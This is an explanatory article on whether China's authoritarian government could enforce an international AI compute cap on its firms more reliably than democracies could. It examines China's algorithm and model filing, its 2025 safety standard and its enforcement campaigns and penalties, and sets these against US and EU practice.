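# Whether authoritarian states can police their AI firms more reliably than democracies

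## The claim and what reliable enforcement requires

The question of whether authoritarian states can police their AI firms more reliably than democracies comes up mainly in debates about an international limit on AI, such as a treaty to slow or halt the training of the most powerful systems. Such a limit would hold only if each government could make its own companies obey it. An authoritarian state here means one whose rulers face no competitive elections and no courts able to overrule them. China is the main case because it is the authoritarian state with leading AI firms, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Findings about the Chinese Communist Party may not carry over to, say, a Gulf monarchy, which governs through different institutions and has a far smaller AI industry.

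An AI treaty would bind governments, but companies train most of the leading models, so a government that signs is making a promise about what those companies will do. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, shows what that promise could involve. Each government would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and agree "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed this compute cap, a limit on the computing power used to train a model. Governments would report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a new international agency before they began, and would halt any run they discovered above the cap. They would also have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (about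 $500,000 worth in 2025) and move it to a declared site. International inspectors would watch, but national authorities would have to find and move the chips and halt the runs.

### The claim and who makes it

The strongest version of the claim compares a Chinese company and an American company that each start a forbidden training run. The Chinese official in charge can order the company to stop that day, and no judge will suspend the order during a legal challenge. The company cannot fund the election campaign of a politician who would weaken the rule. The Party controls the careers of the officials who oversee the company, and the state controls much of the capital it depends on, so an executive who defied the order would risk far more than a fine. The American regulator needs a statute that covers the case, and then has to defend its order in court against a company with more money than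 the agency.

Legal scholars support parts of this claim. Zhang writes in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that China cracked down quickly on its technology companies between 2020 and 2022, while long legislative processes and judicial oversight often hold back American and European regulators. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Digital Empires*, the Columbia law professor Anu Bradford observed that American companies sometimes go to court to avoid handing data to their government, and that people commonly assume Chinese companies lack this freedom. But Bradford disputes the idea that democratic governments cannot regulate AI effectively, in a September 2023 article listed on Project Syndicate's author page, *Anu Bradford*.

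Writing on AI treaties and pauses rarely argues that authoritarian states can police their AI firms more reliably than democracies. More often it assumes that both kinds of government could control their companies. In *AI 2040*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Existing companies go on training models in monitored data centres, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that the two states would gain control of the chip supply if they "simply tell these companies and factories" to sell only to licensed customers, and send auditors to check. The word "simply" leaves out much of what domestic enforcement would involve in both countries. AI Frontiers' *An International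 AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes placing inspectors inside AI companies and predicts that, after a political shock, a government could quickly have the scheme "enforced at home". The campaign group PauseAI, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, answers the question "what about China?" by proposing a treaty that China must also sign.

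The claim is more explicit in commentary on Chinese regulation. According to OODA Loop's *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI*, "opinions" from the State Council, China's cabinet, work in practice as directives, and the leadership expects ministries and enterprises to comply. Hogue-Spears (2026), in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, comes closest to the strong form of the claim. Hogue-Spears argues that when a Chinese laboratory builds a model with dangerous hacking abilities, the question "will not be whether the Chinese government can control the model", but how little Beijing needs to add to its existing rules.

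That argument concerns the release of finished models, though. An American agency can also act quickly when an existing legal power fits the case. Hogue-Spears records that in June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched two powerful models, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days.

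Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue the opposite in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that American companies would more or less obey a treaty because the rule of law backs treaties in the United States and allied countries, while Party members would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They expect Beijing to sign an agreement in order to cheat, and they cite Germany under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as precedents. Almost all their evidence comes from trade agreements and older arms treaties rather than from China's handling of its AI companies. They do not dispute Beijing's power over its firms, but they fear Beijing would use that power to protect violations.

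### Capacity, will and visibility

The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because "reliable" covers three conditions. Capacity is a state's ability to detect and stop violations by firms. Will is whether the leadership wants the rule enforced even when that means sacrificing other goals. Visibility is how well people outside the government can tell whether firms comply. A treaty partner needs all three, but a state can have any one without the others.

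Dodge and Hochberg describe a China that has the capacity to enforce the treaty, because it controls its companies firmly, but has no wish to apply it, and foreigners have no way to check. A state could also have only the will to enforce it. Suppose the Chinese leadership sincerely wanted to stop the training of models with dangerous abilities. Someone would have to judge which models those were, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing still lacks a clearly empowered body for evaluating the risks of the most advanced AI, even though many ministries have a stake in it. The leadership's sincerity would also not prove to Washington that China was complying.

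American social media has visibility without reliable enforcement. The companies' failures to protect data and moderate content are public knowledge, as Bradford told Hendrix, but regulators lack the legal means to act on much of the problem. A federal law known as Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what users post, and Congress has been either unable or unwilling to change the rules.

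In mid-2026, neither Washington nor Beijing showed much will to slow AI down. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reported in July that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had petitioned Washington to help pace the industry, but that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. According to *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026), President Trump called off the first version of an order on voluntary model testing because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. He signed a milder version two weeks later.

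AI Frontiers treats political will as the only condition really missing. It proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors read-only access to each company's messages, code and records of computing use, which would provide the visibility without new technology. This may be right about the laboratories that both governments declare, but each government would still have to find undeclared projects and compel its companies to admit the inspectors.

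### When a firm complies

From the firm's side, capacity and will matter through what they lead it to expect. A firm that cares only about money complies when

p × s > g

where p is the chance that the state catches and punishes it, s is the penalty and g is the gain from breaking the rule.

In an example with invented numbers, a company stands to gain 50 million yuan from a forbidden training run. If the probability of punishment, p, is 0.2 and the fine is 10 million yuan, its expected loss is 2 million, so it goes ahead. More inspectors would not deter it, because even certain punishment would cost it only 10 million. If the penalty were instead exclusion from a market worth 500 million yuan, the expected loss at the same p would be 100 million, twice the gain. The company would then obey, as it would at any p above 0.1.

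The chance p is the chance that the state detects a violation multiplied by the chance that it then chooses to punish it. If the authorities detect 40% of violations and punish half of those, p is the 0.2 above. Now suppose the leadership badly wants a company to succeed, and the authorities still detect 40% of its violations but punish only a tenth of those. For this company, p drops to 0.04 and the expected loss to 20 million yuan, so breaking the rule is profitable again even though the law and the inspectors are the same. The state's power to close a company down therefore deters it only to the extent that the company believes the state would use it.

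Outsiders seldom see what a firm believes about p and s. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) quotes a filing in which the Chinese developer Zhipu said it could not be sure that regulators would always find it in compliance, and warned of "significant legal, financial and operational consequences". Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Zhipu thought punishment was. It does at least suggest that Zhipu had more than fines in mind.

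### The enforcing bodies and how hard they press

In China the main enforcer is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which has central and provincial offices. It issued the country's 2023 measures on generative AI jointly with six other bodies, which Zhang lists as the state planning commission, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security. The United States has no counterpart to the CAC. Its Commerce Department administers export controls and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission pursues deceptive business practices. American states enforce their own AI laws, and Wu points out in *Techno-Federalism* that they have taken the lead over the federal government.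 In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, and national authorities enforce most of the rest.

Specialists disagree about how much the Chinese bodies demand. Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and burdensome in the world. After the 2023 measures, some companies waited several months for permission to launch, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial applications. Zhang considers the regime strategically lenient, with rules that give the Chinese public little protection and mainly signal to the industry that the state wants it to grow. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can spend months preparing for censorship tests while the public gains very little protection against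 other harms. They also describe different years. Zhang wrote in 2024, and Sheehan notes that over the two years to June 2026 the government took up further issues, including the labelling of AI-generated content and psychological harm to users.

Wu argues that comparing democracy with autocracy is misleading because technology companies and local governments do part of the regulating in both countries. If that is correct, the type of regime will predict less about enforcement than either supporters or opponents of the strong claim suppose.

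### Rules on content and rules on training

China's experience so far is mostly in controlling what models say. The main aim of its 2023 measures was to keep chatbots within the country's limits on information. According to Sheehan, before launching a model, companies must ask it thousands of questions on sensitive topics, and it must answer at least 90% of them "correctly". A treaty would instead restrict which models companies may train. Success in enforcing content rules is poor evidence that China would be able and willing to enforce training rules.

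Content is easy to check because anyone with an account can ask a public chatbot a forbidden question at any time after launch, and a launch without approval is itself visible. Training is harder to check because it happens inside a data centre, and the company may never release the result. Hogue-Spears explains that the Chinese measures apply to services offered to the public and exclude research and internal tools. A company could therefore train a powerful model and keep it for its own use without ever facing the existing test, even though such a model would matter a great deal under a treaty.

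Enforcers also have little time. On the figures in the draft from If Anyone Builds It, 16 H100 chips together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and would need two years at full speed to reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 1,600 would reach it in about a week, or somewhat longer in practice, since chips rarely run at full speed. An authority that first hears of a model when the company submits it for testing has missed the violation.

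As for will, according to Zhang, China adopted its early AI rules mainly because it feared the technology would weaken the Party's control over public discussion. The Party enforces those rules in its own interest. A compute cap would require the Party to hold back an industry it counts on for growth and national strength, and to do so partly for the benefit of foreigners.

Some of the experience should still transfer. The regulators who began meeting companies about their algorithms in 2022 had only a crude understanding of the technology, and Sheehan reports that years of meetings have greatly improved it. Hogue-Spears argues that Beijing could extend its assessments from content to dangerous capabilities with new technical standards and no new legal theory. But both describe checks on models that companies want to release, and the American controls of June 2026 also dealt with access to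 finished models. A government enforcing a compute cap would have to know who holds the chips and what is running on them, and a system for approving chatbots does not collect that information.

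## How China tests and registers AI models before release

A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public usually reports its algorithm to the CAC and submits the model itself to the provincial CAC office for testing before launch. Both procedures are called *bei'an* ("putting on record"), and English-language writers often treat them as a single "algorithm registry". They differ greatly in how much work they require and how much power they give officials. A third, shorter procedure covers products built on a model that has already passed.

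### Algorithm filing

Algorithm filing began in March 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what a user sees next. China already kept government records of construction projects, published books and the colours of cars. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* explains that such registries are explicitly not licensing systems. The 2022 rules follow that tradition by letting a company launch its service before filing, though it must file within ten working days of the launch.

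The duty applies to services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", terms the rules don't define. In practice, it covers every AI service open to the public in China, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026).

The company fills in an online form, providing its business licence and naming the employee responsible for the algorithm. It describes the algorithm's data sources, architecture and logic, and attaches a report assessing its own security risks. The CAC provides seven templates for this report, so a company that dispatches delivery drivers answers different questions from one that runs a chatbot. The company also gives details of the product, including its monthly active users and its protections for minors. Sheehan found in the CAC's user manual that companies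 must list all the open-source and self-built datasets they trained on. Officials then check that the paperwork is in order, and the CAC publishes a short summary.

In January 2023 the registration duty spread to "deep synthesis", a category that largely overlaps with generative AI. The CAC also added a separate process for companies that supply the technology to other businesses, so one model can have two entries. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that Baidu filed its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and website and once for its business products.

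### Model filing

The more demanding procedure has less basis in the written rules, which the 2023 generative AI measures left largely unchanged from 2022. The April 2023 draft would have required every provider to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before serving the public. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the final version kept the assessment only for services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people, and otherwise referred back to algorithm filing.

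Officials nevertheless built a second procedure alongside the first. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous author, reconstructed it from official documents and from interviews between April and June 2024 with several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through it. One lawyer said that the practice had started first and that formal law-making might follow.

A company normally completes algorithm filing before it starts model filing. Lawyers have disagreed on whether the company then applies for model filing itself or waits for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to ask. Either way, it sends the CAC's provincial office a set of documents with five attachments. The longest is a self-assessment report on the company's own tests. The others are the user service agreement, the rules for people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords, and the test questions the company used.

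The company also gives the provincial office accounts to use the model before launch. Officials test it by asking questions, though some lawyers said that the CAC contracts out the testing to outside agencies. All the lawyers expected political and other sensitive content to be the main concern. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company trains the model further and officials test it again, until they are satisfied. No company formally fails, but one that cannot satisfy the testers goes without a filing number, in some cases for a long time.

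Some of the lawyers said that provincial offices run these tests, while others said the offices only forward the documents to the central CAC. Practice may differ by province. Once a model has passed, the provincial office announces it and the central CAC adds it to a national list.

Pi and colleagues, who worked from official documents up to late 2025, also distinguish algorithm filing, a procedural check done entirely online, from model filing, a substantive review that includes repeated consultations and tests at the local CAC office. They found no explicit legal basis for the offline part of model filing.

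### The 2025 safety standard

At first companies learned what would satisfy officials largely by talking to them. A Chinese standards body then released a draft with specific tests in October 2023 and a technical document in February 2024. That document was developed into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives the standard in English. State institutes drafted it together with companies whose own models are tested, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for model filing.

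The standard requires a company to check a random sample of a source before collecting training data from it. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" material, the company may not use that source. By Sheehan's account, the October 2023 draft had set the limit at 4%. The company must repeat the check after collection. The standard also covers annotation, the labelling of examples from which a model learns. Companies must write separate rules for labels that teach the model a skill and labels that teach it to avoid forbidden output. The person who labels an item may not also review it, and a reviewer must approve every item used to teach the model to avoid forbidden output.

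At least 90% of the finished model's sampled outputs must contain none of the 31 kinds of risk listed in the standard. The model must refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse anything sensitive. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries and the bank of test questions at least 2,000, according to a compliance guide from Tech Jacks Solutions.

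A pass rate of this kind works better for testing censorship than it would for testing dangerous capabilities. A model that answers 2,000 questions once each could give 200 unacceptable answers and still reach 90%, even if one of the 200 were a usable recipe for a chemical weapon. An assessor worried about weapons would have to fail the model for that one answer, and would need to try much harder to elicit it than a fixed list of questions allows. The standard's purpose explains this design. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) concludes that China's standards for generative AI reflect the leadership's concern about output that the Party finds objectionable.

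### Application registration

Many companies build products on someone else's model. A travel agency might add an assistant that passes each question to Alibaba's model and displays the reply. If that model has completed model filing, the agency registers its product with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) instead of repeating the tests. The CAC's latest notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), sets out this registration requirement. Products already on the market must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

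This saves officials a lot of work and lets them trace a bad answer from a product back to the model behind it. It also means the new product relies on the original model's tests, although the second company's own instructions and documents can change how the model responds.

### What the counts measure

The algorithm registry and the CAC's list of filed models count different things, and adding them together would count many products twice. Pi and colleagues compiled the registry batches that the CAC had published by November 2025 and found 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations. Tencent had the most, with 33, and 76% of the organisations had one each. The total includes algorithms for shopping recommendations and delivery dispatch as well as chatbots.

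The figures for model filing and application registration come from the CAC itself. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the CAC's totals for the end of 2025, and the November 2026 notice updates them.

| Procedure | What one entry stands for | Late 2025 | 31 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | An algorithm in a particular role | 5,822 (November) | no comparable count |
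| Model filing | A generative AI service | 748 (December) | 1,245 |
| Application registration | A product that calls a filed model | 435 (December) | 955 |

Companies completed 446 model filings in 2025, or about 37 a month, and 497 in the first ten months of 2026, or about 50 a month. Application registration is growing even faster. Local offices registered 224 products in September and October 2026, compared with 330 in all of 2025.

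Comparing the lists gives a rough idea of how many companies stop after algorithm filing, the lighter procedure. About 3,900 of the registry's entries (67%) are for generative AI services aimed at end users. A month later, the CAC counted only 1,183 filed models and registered applications combined. Some of the other 2,700 or so products may never have launched, and others may fall outside the heavier procedure, so the gap is not necessarily evidence of evasion. But it is consistent with Bit Wise's finding that many models go no further than algorithm filing.

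### Registration or licence?

Specialists disagree about whether China's system amounts to licensing, in which a company must wait for permission, or registration, in which it only has to inform the state. The answer affects how far a treaty could rely on the system.

Sheehan argues that officials turned registration into something close to licensing during 2023 by refusing to accept a model's registration until they were satisfied that the model was safe. Zhang says the 2023 measures introduced a licensing requirement, but that officials soon relaxed it. Many companies now only have to register their security assessments with a local CAC office, according to Zhang, who interviewed lawyers and legal scholars in December 2023.

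Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in the translation AGORA reproduces, requires a security assessment and a filing. The measures mention permits only in Article 23, which requires companies to obtain any that other laws demand. The written rules therefore describe a registration and do not settle the matter in Zhang's favour. If a licence exists, officials created it through practice.

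The lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed support Sheehan on that practice, at least for public chatbots. Speaking some months after Zhang's interviews, they described a procedure they had worked through themselves, with tests before launch and repeated rounds of correction. Their evidence also suggests how Zhang's sources could have been right about what they saw. Algorithm filing is close to a formality, and a company whose product calls a filed model only registers locally, so a lawyer with mostly such clients would see a light system. This explanation is a guess about whom Zhang spoke to. The procedure may also have been relaxed temporarily in late 2023, since the lawyers told Bit Wise that it kept changing.

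Later evidence suggests that filing has become faster but still delays companies. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to streamline model filing and cut its cost to companies. In February 2026 Beijing officials announced that one-on-one guidance had reduced the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Companies in the city had filed 216 models by then. The city has an interest in advertising its speed, and some local governments pay companies for completed filings. Even at two months, though, filing is more than a notification, because companies wait for an answer.

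Algorithm filing is the lighter procedure, and the 2022 rules let a company file after launch. Pi and colleagues therefore overstate the requirement when they treat the whole system, including algorithm filing, as approval before market entry. Their description may be more accurate for mobile apps, since some app stores now refuse new listings that lack an algorithm filing number.

Model filing is thus best understood as a de facto licence for generative AI services offered to the Chinese public. Because the process is informal, officials can ask for more changes without issuing a refusal that a company could challenge, and they can add a new concern without waiting for a new law. They can also relax their demands without announcing it. A foreign government that relied on this process would therefore depend on official habits that no published rule requires. Some Chinese scholars want a firmer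 basis. A non-binding model law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes an AI regulator and express licences for high-risk activities, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

### What the gate misses

The Chinese technology outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models and that about 45% had completed model filing. Some of the rest may not have needed to file, because Article 2 of the measures exempts research and internal use. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions, which Bit Wise points out may never have meant to launch them.

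Testers also can't observe the training run, because they see only a finished model. Developers sometimes file an algorithm well before a famous release, but filing doesn't replace oversight of training. DeepSeek had two entries in the registry by November 2025, the first from June 2024, seven months before it launched the model that made it famous. The CAC therefore knew of DeepSeek as a developer well before that launch, but the filing rules did not require the company to report when it began a large training run or how much computing power it would use.

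Products sold only to businesses are a partial gap in testing. Zhang treats them as outside the measures. Bit Wise reports, citing industry insiders, that officials read "public-facing" broadly and had drawn in some products meant only for business users. Many such products also appear in the lighter system's registry, where about 20% of entries, or more than 1,100, are listed under technical support for business clients. The CAC therefore knows of many of these suppliers but has not tested their models.

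The measures are less clear about open-weight models, which DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers release. Anyone can download and run such a model's trained parameters, or weights, and nobody can recall them. The measures define a provider as someone who uses generative AI to provide services, including through APIs, and do not mention publishing weights. A Chinese company that runs a downloaded model as a public chatbot clearly has to file, but it is unclear from the text whether a developer has to file before only posting the weights. In practice, a developer with its own public chatbot will usually file the model for that reason, but a model released only abroad or for research could go unfiled.

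A model that runs on a user's own device can still fall within the system. The CAC's filings for September and October 2026 included three services that run on mobile phones, and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported seven in the previous two months. In each case, a company is offering a service that officials can name and suspend. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, copies already downloaded would go on working even if the CAC punished the developer.

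### Whether officials can verify what companies submit

Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. Their doubt is reasonable but unconfirmed, because they worked from published documents and could not observe the CAC's internal process. The seriousness of the problem depends on which part of the submission an official wants to check.

A model's answers to questions are the easiest thing for officials to check. Suppose a company reports a pass rate of 95% and an official uses the test account to ask the model 1,000 randomly chosen questions. If the true rate is 90%, the official's estimate will fall within about two percentage points of it 19 times out of 20, which is close enough to reveal the exaggeration. This takes a few days' work and no access to the company's premises. The company could still connect the test account to a more cautious version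 than the one it launches, but officials and users can ask the public product the same questions afterwards. Bit Wise found signs that the CAC stays in contact with companies after launch.

A model's training history is much harder to check. Inspectors cannot tell from a test account whether 3% or 8% of a source was objectionable before the company filtered it, or whether the same person labelled and reviewed an example. Article 19 of the measures entitles them to an explanation of where training data came from and how the company labelled it, along with any technical help they need. An inspector with enough time and skill could compare those explanations with the stored data, but there is little evidence of how often this happens. CSET also questions how far China can enforce the standard's stricter requirements while its AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

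The regulators' technical skill was a weakness at the start. Sheehan cites a *Wall Street Journal* account of a meeting at which CAC officials understood so little of the technical detail that ByteDance's representatives resorted to metaphors. The regulators have learned a lot since then, but their workload has also grown. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering full tests only for high-risk models. It had accepted 190 models by that August. The total is now more than six times as high, and the load is uneven, with the capital accounting for 30% according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). Shorter waiting times could mean that companies arrive better prepared now that they have a national standard, or that officials look less closely. The published totals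 fit either explanation, because the CAC does not release the number of applications or test rounds, or the models that never got through.

### What a compute cap would need

As built, the system could help enforce a compute cap only when a company that broke the cap wanted to sell the resulting model to the Chinese public. The CAC knows who the developers are, has a named contact at each, and controls a step they cannot easily skip. If it refused to accept any model trained above the cap, the company would lose the domestic consumer market, a far larger penalty than most fines. That threat would do little to deter a company that planned to use the model internally or sell it only abroad.

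Officials could easily add questions to the form. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) calls the registry "regulatory scaffolding" because officials can attach new duties to it without building a new system, and they have repeatedly done so. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions, which the University of Cologne's blog on AI regulation describes as the first national rules of their kind. By the end of October the CAC's list of completed filings included a companion service.

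For a compute cap, the most useful new entries would be the size of the model and the amount of data it was trained on. Engineers estimate the computing power behind a language model's main training run with a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, processed in training. The 6 is there because training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would have used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times the cap in the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Companies already describe their architecture and data sources in their filings, so officials would need only a little more information to estimate C.

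The estimate relies on numbers the company supplies. If the company reported 1 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, the estimate would drop to 6 × 10²³ and the model would appear legal. Strong test results might arouse suspicion, but better data or methods could explain them too. The estimate also omits later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which improves a model by trial and error and can use a lot of computing power. To catch a false report, officials would need evidence independent of the company's own paperwork, such as records of chip purchases, data-centre usage logs and electricity consumption, which neither filing procedure collects.

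The draft treaty has governments report large runs before they begin, so China would also have to make companies declare such runs in advance. Officials would need the power to enter a data centre while the chips are working. China would have to drop the exemption for research and internal use, at least for developers with large clusters, and require clearance before anyone publishes the weights of a large model. The 2023 measures regulate services, so these duties would probably need a new law or regulation. The duties would apply to far fewer organisations than the 3,787 in the algorithm registry, most of which have filed one algorithm and are unlikely to own enough chips to come near the cap.

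## Inspections, campaigns and penalties after release

A chatbot that has passed the CAC's tests can still break the rules later if its developer changes the model or users find a way around its filters. Other products reach the public without any tests. The CAC and its provincial offices therefore also police services after release. One of their main priorities in 2026 was enforcing a new duty to label AI-generated content.

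The labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and require two labels. One must be noticeable to users, such as a line of text on a picture. The other is hidden in the file's metadata and records which service produced the content. According to Legal 500, the requirements differ for text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and a mandatory national standard sets the technical details. Platforms where people post content must also check files for the hidden label and notify viewers.

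### How officials find violations

Platforms do much of the searching for violations. A July CAC notice, published by Xinhua as *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), describes how several provincial offices look for them. Beijing's office combines the platforms' own checks with routine patrols, technical screening and follow-up of tips. Guangdong's adds manual review, on-site supervision and summonses. Jiangsu's opened a complaints window for five kinds of violation, including data poisoning (planting misleading material in AI training data). The central CAC also takes public complaints through a reporting platform that Legal 500 dates to June 2026.

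App stores also screen AI apps, including those from small developers that officials have never heard of. Huawei's store now checks whether a generative AI app has completed its filing and whether it labels its output. By September, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo were retesting samples of apps already on sale, according to a second CAC notice, Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

Platforms sometimes tighten their own rules at about the time the regulator acts. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that the CAC published ten enforcement cases in September 2025, at least one involving AI safety assessments. It also records another batch, published on 12 February 2026, about platforms carrying unlabelled AI content. The next day, the social media platform Xiaohongshu said it would limit the reach of AI posts that users had not labelled. *Xiaohongshu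 to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* (Dou, 2026) links the decision to complaints about lifelike fake videos of public figures made with a ByteDance model, so the CAC's action may have been only part of the reason.

Self-checks work better against a platform's users than against the platform itself. A company loses little by deleting a stranger's fake video, and doing so pleases the regulator. But a developer that reported its own untested model would be giving officials evidence against itself, and one that had broken a compute cap would have even more reason to keep quiet.

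### From a summons to a shutdown

The mildest formal response is usually a summons to a meeting where officials tell a company's managers what they have found and what must change. Officials can also order a correction, issue a warning, impose a fine, have an app removed from stores or close a service. They don't have to take these steps in order. The September notice reserves warnings, fines, removal and closure for services that refuse to correct the problem, but officials have closed at least one small service without announcing an earlier warning.

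The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised fines. Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* describes one tier of fines, from 500,000 to 2 million yuan for a business and from 50,000 to 200,000 yuan for the person responsible. If the conduct causes "extremely serious damages" to cybersecurity, the maximum rises to 10 million yuan for the business and 1 million for the person. Under the old law, even operators of critical infrastructure faced at most 1 million yuan (about $143,000) for failing in their security duties, according to the Library of Congress.

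The maximum fine of ten million yuan is still small for a leading AI company. In July 2026 the developer Zhipu raised about HK$31.4 billion (roughly $4 billion) in a single share sale, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), which is more than 2,000 times that amount. The law firm Latham & Watkins also ties the maximum to "particularly serious consequences", which a missing label would rarely cause. Deterring a large company therefore requires other penalties, such as loss of market access or punishment of its managers.

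### What ByteDance and smaller companies faced

On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced action against three ByteDance products for failing to label AI content effectively. They were the video editor Jianying (called CapCut abroad), the image and video generator Jimeng, and Maoxiang, an app for creating and talking to AI characters. Inspections had uncovered the problem, according to *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026). Local offices summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties" on the staff responsible. The measures did not include a fine.

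This case is good evidence that the CAC is willing to embarrass one of the country's largest technology companies in public, but weaker evidence that the rules work. ByteDance left content unlabelled even though the labelling duty was almost eight months old and the company has plenty of engineers who could have implemented it. The announcement omitted how much content had gone unlabelled and what the penalties for staff were.

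The CAC published its next batch of ten cases on 15 September, without the companies' full names. Two concern AI, and Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) gives the details. In one, a company in Sichuan ran a mini-program (a small app inside the messaging service WeChat) that chatted with users and generated images. The mini-program had neither visible nor hidden labels and added none when users exported their content, and the company had not carried out the required security assessment. The authorities ordered the mini-program offline.

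The other company, in Jiangsu, resold access to large models through two websites, which passed users' questions to several developers' models and returned the answers. It had not carried out a security assessment. The local office issued a warning, told the company to correct the problem and required it to deal strictly with the people responsible. HexCode (2026) concludes in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* that a company cannot leave all its legal duties to the developer whose model it uses. HexCode adds that some products that call someone else's model may not need their own assessment, which fits the shorter registration procedure for such products.

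Neither AI case led to a fine. Six of the other eight cases did, mostly for poor security or misuse of personal data, but the CAC did not publish the amounts. The CAC also chose which cases to publicise, so they may not be typical of the penalties it imposes.

Regulators may have closed the Sichuan company's mini-program but only warned ByteDance because they favour big companies. The different penalties could also reflect the Sichuan company's second violation, or the fact that closing a mini-program disrupts far fewer people than closing Jianying would. Two cases aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

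One of the cybersecurity cases shows that an order to correct a problem doesn't guarantee a fix. Officials told a hospital in Henan to repair its systems after they found that weak passwords exposed patient records. When they checked again, they found 700 vulnerabilities still on its network, including 73 high-risk ones that an attacker could exploit, and fined both the hospital and the manager responsible. The CAC doesn't say how often its offices make such follow-up checks.

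### How a campaign works

Much Chinese enforcement comes in campaigns, in which higher authorities order a short, intense drive against one kind of violation. The CAC runs a series of them every year under the name *Qinglang* ("Clear and Bright").

For each campaign, the central cyberspace office chooses a target and a time limit and sends an order to its provincial counterparts. Sinocism's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* (2026) translates one such order, for a two-month drive against malicious rumours about companies, addressed to the Party's cyberspace offices in every province. The provincial offices then call in the platforms in their area, assign tasks and carry out inspections. Platforms search for violations and delete what they find. At the end, the central office publishes national totals and selected cases as a warning to others, then moves on to another target.

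Political scientists who study China often explain campaigns as a substitute for steady supervision. Leaders in Beijing cannot watch every local office all year. Local officials have more tasks than they can finish, so they concentrate on whatever their superiors are asking about. A campaign makes that priority clear to everyone. Offices move staff onto it, departments that usually work separately cooperate, and an official with nothing to report looks idle. When the campaign ends, the staff go back to their other work and the chance of punishment falls.

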